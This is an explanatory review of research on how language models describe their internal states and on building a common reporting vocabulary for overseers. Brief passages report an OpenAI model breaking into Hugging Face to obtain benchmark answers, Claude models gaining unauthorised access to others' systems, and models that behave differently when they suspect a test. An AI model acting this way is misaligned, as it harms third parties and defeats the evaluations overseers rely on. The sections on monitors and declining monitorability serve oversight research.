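# How AI models describe their internal states, and whether overseers can build a common reporting vocabulary

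## What is a model's self-report, and why would overseers want a common form?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. A user can ask it how sure it is, why it chose an answer, or what happened inside it while it worked. Its reply, whether in words or as a rating, is a self-report. Models word their self-reports differently, and it is often unclear whether they work differently inside or only use different words.

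In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "what are you?", without answering it. Dadfar gave them no vocabulary and told them to invent words for whatever they found, if anything. They could end on a single word or on nothing. In one early passage, Llama called a brief pause in its processing a "Cerebral Hiccup". Across the runs, Llama's accounts featured "loop", "surge", "shimmer", "pulse" and "void", while Qwen's featured "mirror", "expand" and "resonance". Qwen also used "loop" and "shimmer", but Dadfar describes its vocabulary as largely different from Llama's.

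Someone comparing the two transcripts would want to know whether "surge" and "resonance" name the same thing, and whether either word refers to anything inside the model. The transcripts alone don't provide enough information to answer either question.

### Activations, layers and training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next word, it processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for the token, called an activation, by revising the list from the layer before. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and in Qwen 2.5 32B each list holds 5,120 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens activations to neural activity in a brain. A model's "internal state" usually means some pattern in its activations.

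The layer a researcher reads matters. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that two kinds of introspective behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models were most sensitive to interference about two-thirds of the way through the models' layers, while another kind was most sensitive at an earlier layer.

Developers set a model's weights, the fixed numbers that govern its computation, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, including much human writing about thoughts and feelings. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and describes itself. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A variant that takes less compute leaves the main weights unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour or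 connects two models.

Models with the same pretraining can give quite different self-reports after different post-training. Lindsey compared public Claude models with variants that had the same pretraining but were post-trained to avoid refusals. Some of the older public models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their variants did better.

### Three sources of words about internal states

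The most obvious source is what the model says about itself. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, sorts these statements by whether they describe the model's internal mechanisms, its behavioural traits, its uncertainty, or its weights, for instance what a round of fine-tuning changed in them.

When a model explains an answer, it runs a further computation that starts from the answer already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation need not involve whatever produced the answer. The model could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. A fluent account with no basis in the state it claims to describe is a confabulation. Reading more transcripts does little to identify confabulations, because when an explanation leaves out a known cause of the answer, the explaining computation may have ignored that cause or used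 it without naming it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can influence the answer, so it is more likely than a later explanation to be part of the process that produced the answer. It can still contradict the answer, however. When Dadfar ran a version of the same task on xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, the model sometimes described inner experience in its visible reasoning and then denied it in its final output.

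The remaining source is a verbalizer, a language model that researchers train to turn activations into text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that some verbalizers, known as activation oracles, answer questions about the activations they receive. Others write free descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation accurate. The verbalizer, rather than the model under study, writes the words, and it can make things up. In one of Anthropic's examples, the verbalizer wrote that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it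 did not.

These sources can give different accounts of the same task. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic's researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491, along with a calculating tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict, so its answer alone gave no sign of a problem. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the advance calculation with a separate method that traces which internal features contribute to an output. Where the model wrote its answer, the verbalizer's text also referred to deception and to something being incorrect. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it was planning to deceive.

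Visible reasoning can leave things out in the same way. In a simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. The verbalizer's text for the same transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers couldn't directly observe how the model interpreted the situation, so they used indirect checks. In one, they made the test scenarios more realistic, and signs of suspicion in the verbalizer's text became rarer, as expected if the text reflected something about the model's internal state.

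### Idiolect, schema, fidelity, grounding and comparability

An idiolect is the vocabulary that one model or model family habitually uses to describe itself. (A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Llama, Qwen, Claude or GPT.) Patients have idiolects too. One calls a numb foot "fizzy" and another calls it "dead", so clinics give everyone the same form, with an outline of the body to mark and a pain scale from 0 to 10. The form is a schema, a fixed set of categories or questions that every report must use.

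Forms lose information. If a form records both a burning pain and a throbbing pain as a 6, it omits a difference that the doctor may need to know about. Fidelity is how much of the difference between internal states a report preserves.

A report is grounded if it would have changed had the internal state been different. A patient who says "can't complain" every morning, whether well or ill, gives an ungrounded report, even on days when it is true. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is correct, but the model learned it in training rather than by inspecting its own architecture. Researchers can test for grounding by changing the model's activations and checking whether the report changes with them. In concept injection, for example, they add the vector of a known concept and see whether the model reports it.

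Comparability means that the same word or score stands for the same thing in different models. Two patients can rate their pain honestly, with scores that rise and fall as the pain does, yet one may give a 7 to the same level of pain that the other rates a 4.

Even if two models each give grounded reports, an overseer can't assume that the reports are comparable. The patients show why, and Dadfar's measurements give a rough picture of the same problem in models. In Llama, the size of the activation at one token better predicted its size at the next in runs with more "loop" words (a correlation of 0.44). In Qwen, runs with more "mirror" words had stronger slow oscillations in activation size (0.62). Qwen also wrote "loop", but other words were the best predictors of its activations, so a reader has no good reason to assume that "loop" means the same thing in a Qwen transcript as in a Llama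 one.

"Surge" in Llama and "resonance" in Qwen look more like translations of each other, since both became more frequent as the largest activation in the run grew (0.44 and 0.54). The match is still loose. Llama's "surge" tracked the largest activation just as well in essays about ocean waves and financial markets, while Qwen's "resonance" tracked it only during self-examination. All these figures are correlations, and Dadfar intervened on activations only in Llama, so the evidence for Qwen does not show grounding in the strict sense.

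If two unlabelled dials both read 30, a formula can convert between them when one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, but not when one is a thermometer and the other a barometer. Similarly, whether models can share a vocabulary depends a good deal on whether their reports describe the same thing on different scales or describe different things. The answer may differ from word to word.

### What overseers would do with comparable reports

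An overseer is anyone who must judge a model's conduct from reports, such as a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator or a regulator. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the work into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. An overseer can do some of this work one model at a time, using whatever vocabulary that model uses, but other parts require comparing models.

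An evaluator may want to know which of two models more often suspects that it is being tested, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's verbalizer indicated such suspicion in Claude on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of the ordinary conversations sampled. A figure for a GPT or Gemini model would be a useful comparison only if it counted the same thing.

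Overseers also need to follow one model family across versions. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven models a standard question about present experience, 50 times each, at the start of a conversation. An automated judge found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never claimed an experience and Claude 4 Opus claimed one every time. An overseer who had only the answers could not tell whether something inside the newer model had changed or Anthropic's post-training had given it a different way of handling the question. Berg and colleagues suspect that trained disclaimers explain at least part of Opus's unusual pattern, since the model mostly stopped making such claims when an earlier prompt brought up consciousness directly.

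Overseers would also want a common form for comparing incidents across developers. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test, and Anthropic has assessed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other parties' systems. Each developer can investigate its own incidents, but someone has to pool the findings to learn whether the cases share an internal cause, such as a belief that the target was part of a simulation. Whatever the law requires developers to file, pooling works only if the same entry means the same thing in every file.

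### Visible reasoning as a weakening source

For a while, visible reasoning looked like the natural shared medium, because models from different developers all reason in ordinary human language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a unique opportunity for safety because overseers can search the reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They also warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

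The warning has held up. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which draws on the institute's testing of models before their release, finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is behaving as it should. The technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

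OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. It tracks two imperfect stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything out, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can increase control over the written reasoning, as can training on text that other models generated.

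Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended the change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

Overseers still use visible reasoning, and AISI describes the typical monitor as a second AI agent that reviews the first agent's actions and reasoning text. But the less the reasoning contains, the more overseers have to rely on models' own statements and on verbalizers, and the wording of both depends on the model that produces it.

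### Three routes to a common form

Overseers could put reports into a common form by translating through the models' activations, either by mapping one model's activations onto another's or by using verbalizers to put both into English. They could instead leave the models as they are and impose one schema on their reports, as the clinic does with its form. Developers could also train models to report on their internal states in a set format. This builds on the idea behind *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) that a model can learn to describe its own internal representations and mechanisms, possibly better than a different model could.

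## Do model families describe themselves in different vocabularies?

A vocabulary counts as a family's idiolect only if it stays fairly steady across runs and differs from what other families write under the same prompt. Comparing two transcripts can't show this, because even two transcripts from the same model will use different words. Dadfar provides the most direct evidence that the vocabularies differ and that the words track something inside the models.

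### 145 runs on Claude, ChatGPT and Grok

Dadfar began with three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, and collected 145 runs. Each run was one long reply, with no further messages from the experimenter. Dadfar asked for 1,000 observations, called "pulls" in the prompt, because a short question about a model's inner workings tends to get a trained answer, and trained answers should run out over thousands of words.

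Dadfar used several versions of the prompt. The neutral version includes the lines "Something activates. Or nothing does. Examine that." about the model's processing, while a deflationary version includes the claim that the model is "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". All 34 neutral runs ended on a word that Dadfar classes as experiential, such as "wondering" or "unfolding", while 91% of the 37 deflationary runs ended on a mechanical one, such as "process". To check whether the long format alone produces introspective words, Dadfar also ran ten sessions that asked for 1,500 observations of a forest at dawn. These produced words such as "canopy", "moss" and "dew", and no introspective vocabulary.

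These runs mostly suggest that model families use similar vocabularies. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all used "shimmer", "pulse", "resonance", "loop" and "fold". Dadfar found Claude's vocabulary the richest and the other two models' wording somewhat different, but reports no word frequencies by model, so it is unclear whether Claude differs from Grok more than Claude runs differ from one another.

Dadfar treats the overlap in vocabulary as support for the study's thesis, arguing that if the models were only retrieving phrases from their training text, different training text should have produced different words. Yet when Qwen later favours different words from Llama, Dadfar counts that as support too, since it suggests that each architecture develops its own terms for its own dynamics. Either inference might be right on its own, but together they leave it unclear what pattern of vocabulary would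 have counted against the thesis. The first is also weaker than it seems, because developers draw on much of the same public writing, and plenty of it already describes inner life as shimmering, pulsing and resonating.

### Words and activations in Llama and Qwen

Outside researchers can't read the activations of Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, so Dadfar moved to two models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, and ran the neutral prompt 50 times on each. For every run, Dadfar counted words in small groups of near-synonyms. Llama's "loop" group also includes "recursive", "circular" and "iteration", and Qwen's "mirror" group includes "reflect" and "reflection".

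Dadfar also recorded the activation at one early layer for every token and reduced it to a single number, its overall size. A run therefore yields a long series of sizes, which Dadfar summarised in several ways:

- Autocorrelation is how well the size at one token predicts the size at the next.
- Low-frequency spectral power is how strongly the sizes rise and fall in slow waves.
- The peak is the largest size in the run.

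Dadfar then correlated the word counts with these measures across the 50 runs. (A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) As a control, Dadfar had the models write 25 ordinary texts for each word group on subjects where the same words come up, such as roller coasters and knitting for "loop" or lakes and polished metal for "mirror".

| Model | Word group | Activation measure | r in self-examination | r in ordinary text |
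|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | loop | autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama | surge | peak size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | mirror | slow waves | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | expand | slow waves | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | resonance | peak size | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Dadfar's main evidence is the "loop" row. The correlation nearly vanished in the ordinary texts, even though they had about 39 loop words each, compared with 4.4 in the self-examinations. If writing the word "loop" were enough to produce the activation pattern, the roller-coaster essays should have shown it clearly. "Surge" is the exception because it tracks peak size in ordinary text too, and Dadfar accepts that this link is not specific to self-examination.

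The table does not establish that the models have separate idiolects. Both models wrote "loop", "shimmer", "surge" and "resonance", but Dadfar counted different word groups in each. None of the nine main comparisons Dadfar lists pairs Qwen's "loop" with autocorrelation or Llama's "mirror" with slow waves. Those crossed tests would show whether one word stands for different things in different models. Without them, the study shows only that each model has some words that go with some features of its activations.

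### How much the correlations can bear

Dadfar also checked ten common words against the same measures in Llama. One of them, "pull", correlates with autocorrelation at 0.40, nearly as strongly as "loop" does. The prompt calls each numbered observation a "pull", so the word's count partly reflects how many observations the model wrote. List length may also explain the "loop" result. A long numbered list repeats the same layout on every line, which may make the activation sizes more regular, and it also gives the model more chances to write "loop".

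The obvious remedy is to control for length statistically. Dadfar chose not to for the introspective words, arguing that deeper self-examination causes longer text, so length is part of the effect. That may be true, but runs might instead grow long for some unrelated reason and so contain more of every word, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Dadfar replies that the ordinary texts were even longer and showed no correlation, but those texts were essays and lacked the numbered layout.

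The contrast between 0.44 and 0.05 is also less secure than it appears. Dadfar tests whether each correlation differs from zero, but not whether the two differ from each other. With 50 runs on one side and 25 on the other, the standard test for a difference between correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Qwen's "resonance" is also above the threshold, at about 0.09, while Qwen's "mirror" and "expand" are well below it, at about 0.002 each.

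Those two results also hold after correcting for text length. Total spectral power grows so strongly with length that even the word "the" correlated with it at 0.65 in Llama. When Dadfar divided the power by the number of tokens, "mirror" and "expand" still had correlations of 0.60 and 0.59, while those of the common words fell below 0.13. The better statistical evidence is therefore from Qwen, where Dadfar did not intervene on the activations.

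The number of comparisons is also a concern. All nine listed tests remain significant after Dadfar corrects for those nine, but Dadfar did not register the word groups in advance and could choose from several activation measures and many candidate words. Among the ten common words, 16 of 50 tests reached nominal significance, compared with the two or three expected by chance, mostly because of the length problem with spectral power.

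Dadfar went beyond correlation in Llama by steering the model, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it writes. To find the vector, Dadfar compared Llama's activations on the word "glint" in self-descriptions and in descriptions of a lake at sunrise. Adding this vector raised the density of introspective words by 0.59 standard deviations. In 70 runs with and without steering, runs that gained more "shimmer" words also gained more variability in activation size (r = 0.36). This is closer to a test of grounding than the other results, but the vector could be causing both changes without either depending on the other.

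Switching from the neutral to the deflationary prompt changed the density of introspective words by 1.17 standard deviations, about twice as much as steering did. Two of Llama's transcripts differ so much in vocabulary that a reader who saw them without labels could easily think they came from different model families. Under the neutral prompt, Llama described a pulse, "a gentle, rhythmic hum of internal processing". In another run, under the deflationary prompt, it described a "Lexical Retrieval Cascade" that sets off a "Pragmatic Inference" process.

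This evidence comes from one study of two open models, and Dadfar says the most valuable next experiment would be to test a third family. For now, Qwen's "mirror" and "expand" are good candidates for words that track something in the activations during self-examination. "Loop" is a weaker candidate.

### Teaching a model a new word

Dadfar had to infer what each word meant from where it appeared. A more controlled method is to give a model a new word with a known use and then ask the model to define it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

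Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a token for one new word, started its embedding at the value of an existing word's, and froze everything else in the model. They took ordinary questions, appended a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", and paired each question with answers that had a chosen property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the new embedding to make those answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely. The training data contained no definition of the new word.

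They trained words for seven properties, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, with 2,100 training examples for each. To score a word, they measured how much of the distance it covered between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

The new words covered 92% of the distance on average. Gemma could also give some description of what they meant, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalization. When asked about the word trained on wrong answers, it wrote that such answers have "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

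A definition like that might be a confabulation, so the researchers check it by plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the definition and see whether the answers change in the same way. Long definitions covered 83% of the distance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these by condensing Gemma's replies to twelve questions. For at least one word, the researchers suspect that it drew on how Gemma wrote as well as on what Gemma said. Single synonyms did much worse. The most common one covered 25% on average and the best one 39%.

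For comparison, in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate translator model to describe learned prompt vectors in English. Its descriptions kept 32% of the vectors' performance on average.

### The "lack" example

Some of Gemma's synonyms make little sense to people but still change how models answer. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal first experiment, they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word they had taught it using single-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, Gemma gave the ingredients in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had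 not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

In its full reply, Gemma said the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed ten matching words, including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". The etymology was invented, but one of the listed words passed the plug-in test. So the test can confirm that a word has the right effect on a model without confirming the model's explanation of why.

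The synonyms may also partly reflect the word where training started, rather than what the model learned. The researchers started the new embedding at "single" for four of the seven properties, including flattery, and Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word include "unique", "unmatched" and "unrivaled". The word trained to make Gemma say "like" as often as possible also started at "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms covered at most 5% of the distance. The word for short answers started at "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) similarly reports that when a model that handles images and text was asked directly to describe its learned tokens, it usually named the token from which training had started.

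Hewitt and colleagues report only one strange synonym, "lack", that also works in a second model. Google made both models, so the result may reflect shared training data or methods. "Lack" may also be less strange than the term suggests, since a person asked for a "lack answer" could guess that something should be missing from it.

The training method also works on a model from another developer. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B a new word for short answers, which cut its average reply from 303 words to 53. The model gave ordinary synonyms for that word, such as "brief" and "succinct". While explaining another new word, meant for child-friendly answers, it also produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were failed attempts to write the new word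 itself. They didn't test any of the synonyms on another developer's model, so we still don't know whether machine-only synonyms work across model families.

Plug-in evaluation would be easy to run across model families because it needs only text prompts. But it is of limited use to an overseer because it only tests how a model responds to a word used as an instruction. Even if asking for a "surge answer" changed Llama and Qwen in the same way, that would not show that either model writes "surge" when a particular state is present.

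### Specific behaviour, generic descriptions

A model's distinctive vocabulary would matter most to overseers if it carried information about that particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether self-descriptions carry such information, using predictions of behaviour rather than word choice. They ran nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking company policy and blackmail. They compared twelve entries, made up of six small or mid-sized models and two configurations each of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with visible reasoning and one without.

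Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behaviour under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured ones. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's predictions about itself draw on information specific to that model, they should match its behaviour better than its predictions about AI agents in general.

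| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The first set did no better. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was within the margin of error. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave +0.35 for the target model. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers matched that model's own behaviour at +0.27 and the other models' behaviour at +0.25.

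A result like this would be uninteresting if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model to know. To estimate how much they differ, Blandfort and Pawar take the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, divide it by the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, square the result and subtract it from 1. This gives the share of reliable variation that the other models don't explain. It was about 0.04 for academic knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, and up to about 0.97 for the policy tests, where they behave quite differently. The models therefore have distinctive behaviour that their self-descriptions largely miss.

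Part of the low score comes from flat denial. Asked how often it would give in to a user, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% whatever the subject, and a constant answer earns no credit for ranking the conditions. But withheld self-knowledge can't fully explain the score. Questions that let a model answer without admitting anything did not reveal hidden self-knowledge, and when a separate model and the target were both given the target's past results, the separate model predicted the target's behaviour better (+0.28 against +0.19).

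The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 0.15 compared with the same question about AI agents in general. Larger models did no better on the tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare model sizes, although a small improvement is within the margin of error.

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to improve self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The training made the models better at describing their tendency to agree with yes-or-no statements. The correlation between self-description and behaviour rose from −0.17 to about 0.72 in DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 0.76 to about 0.95 in Gemma 4 31B. The fine-tuning also changed the behaviour itself, considerably in Llama but only slightly in Gemma, so a model's self-description can partly reflect how it behaved before the training. The gains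 did not consistently extend to other kinds of behaviour.

A second kind of training taught models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its ability to describe its general tendencies barely changed (+0.18 before, +0.19 after). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the model's activations already contain information about the next reply, which training can connect to a report, whereas no single activation contains how often a behavior occurs across many situations. If they are right, their results don't conflict with Dadfar's, because a model's words could track its current activations without reflecting any special knowledge of its habits.

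*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) reached a similar result by another method. Ten models from nine labs wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers gave each description to other models as an instruction. They then compared the models' choices on 110 preference questions, scoring identical choices as 1. Without the descriptions, unrelated models scored about 0.89 against each other, and a fresh copy of the same model scored 0.979. Reading another model's self-description did not raise the score on average. GLM-4.5-Air's score against DeepSeek V3, for example, fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after it read DeepSeek's description of itself.

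The other models could follow text, since their scores rose to between 0.955 and 0.960 when Babu and colleagues listed the author's actual answers. When they first assigned a model an explicit set of preferences, its self-description conveyed those preferences almost as well as the original instructions did. Babu and colleagues point out that a description can fail this test and still be accurate. Neither they nor Blandfort and Pawar measured vocabulary, so neither result rules out idiolects. But both results suggest that a model's account of its own tendencies, whatever the wording, may contain little that is particular to that model.

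### States, post-training or the prompt?

Developers have a lot of influence over how their models talk about themselves. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI does the same for its models in its Model Spec. Developers apply their guidance about self-description through post-training, and the effects of that training are easiest to see when models deny having experiences.

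Berg and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, models from rival companies, a plain question about present experience, and both replied that they "do not have direct subjective experience". The researchers attribute such replies to fine-tuning. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) prints a reasoning trace from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b which shows that a denial may involve little self-examination. In the trace, the model looks for "the correct response according to the instruction", states that as an AI it has no subjective experience, and answers accordingly.

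Claude 4 Opus answered differently in some of the same experiments, with replies such as "I genuinely don't know". Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave much the same denial as GPT-4o, so the difference isn't shared by all Anthropic models. Versions of one family can differ in how they describe themselves as much as separate families do.

Berg and colleagues also found that a prompt can remove most of these differences. They told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focus and to keep feeding the output back into the input, then asked about present experience. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the other five in every trial. After a prompt to write about the Roman empire, Claude 4 Opus reported one in 82% of trials and the other six never did. The self-focus prompt also made the models' language more alike, with frequent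 mentions of attention and presence.

Berg and colleagues asked each model for exactly five adjectives describing its current state and computed how similar the sets were in meaning. Average similarity was 0.657 after the self-focus prompt, compared with 0.628 after the history prompt, 0.587 after a prompt about consciousness as a concept and 0.603 with no earlier prompt. They interpret the higher similarity after the self-focus prompt as a sign that independently trained models enter a shared state.

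The gap to the history prompt is only 0.029, and the average must include pairs of answers from the same model, because the reported number of pairs, 9,591, is exactly the number of ways to pair 139 answers. If seven models contributed equally, about one pair in seven would come from the same model, and the average could rise simply because each model repeated itself more. The self-focus prompt also supplies some of the recurring vocabulary, above all "focus". Berg and colleagues' plot of the other conditions does show the adjectives scattering more by model, which fits the idea of idiolects in ordinary use, but they don't quantify this.

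Another experiment by Berg and colleagues bears on whether such reports depend on anything internal. When they turned down internal features associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials, compared with 16% when they turned the same features up. They suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious. Turning the features down could also weaken trained disclaimers, and they say that deciding between these explanations would require models that have not had this fine-tuning. Either way, the experiment shows that these features influence what the model says, but not that its words describe an experience.

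Post-training may affect a model's ability to report its internal states as well as the words it uses. The LessWrong post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* describes a failed attempt to reproduce Lindsey's concept-injection results in a large Llama model. Its author suspects that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks.

Even one model under one prompt may not describe itself consistently. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a Gemini model Berg and colleagues' self-focus prompt, then asked it four questions about experience, 30 times each in fresh conversations. They condensed every answer to its main claim and computed instability as 1 minus the average similarity between claims. Instability was 0.343 for these questions, compared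 with 0.192 for open philosophical questions such as free will and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer. Their measure can't fully separate a change of opinion from a change of phrasing, and they tested only one family. Still, if self-reports vary this much within one model, a handful of transcripts from each of two models is very weak evidence of a difference between families.

The evidence doesn't yet show that each model family has its own vocabulary for describing itself. Models do describe themselves in different words, but the prompt has the largest measured effect on word choice, and post-training can change the answers between versions of the same family. The best evidence that internal states affect word choice at all is Qwen's use of "mirror" and "expand" in a single study. An overseer who sees Llama write "surge" where Qwen writes "resonance" should first check whether the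 difference persists with a different prompt and over a few dozen repeats.

None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle whether model families describe themselves in different vocabularies, though it would not be hard to do. Researchers would give several versions from each family the same prompts many times, then test whether the words in the responses identify the family better than they identify the version or the prompt.

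## How can a self-report be checked against the state it describes?

To show that a model's report depends on the state it describes, researchers need to know that state in advance. Correlations between the model's words and its activations aren't enough. The most direct way to know the state is to create it, as Lindsey did in Claude models with concept injection. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the method to targeted neurosurgery.

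Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model might read back its own strange replies and conclude that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules. That doesn't count, because any reader of the transcript could conclude the same.
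- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before putting it into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to grasp. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's internal state so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and finish with "love" because that word is now the most likely. The answer is correct and depends on the altered state, but the model did not recognise that state until it had finished writing.

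Lindsey tests for this recognition indirectly, by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an urge to say "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

### Concept injection, step by step

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" each of 50 random words, and record the activation at one layer just before it replies.
2. From each word's activation, subtract the average activation for other words. The difference is the word's concept vector.
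3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On injection trials, add the concept vector at the chosen layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply, so that new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Have another model grade the reply. It passes only if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept.

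At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. The public Claude models reported no detections in 100 control trials.

In most failures, the model denied detecting an injected thought. With the "ocean" vector added, Opus 4.1 said it detected none, then wrote "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A yes-or-no form would record only the denial, although the concept had clearly influenced the text. With stronger injections, the concept dominated the whole reply. When "vegetables" was injected, for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

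Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. An overseer who asks a model an open question in ordinary use can expect to learn even less, since most real states are probably less distinct than an injected one.

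The successful replies include many details that the experiment doesn't check. With "poetry" injected, Opus 4.1 described something arriving "like a gentle intrusion or a whisper". The injection confirms that the model detected something and that it was about poetry, but not that it arrived in this way, and Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated. Idiolects would show most in this descriptive wording, so an overseer could leave the wording out of a common form without losing anything this test has confirmed.

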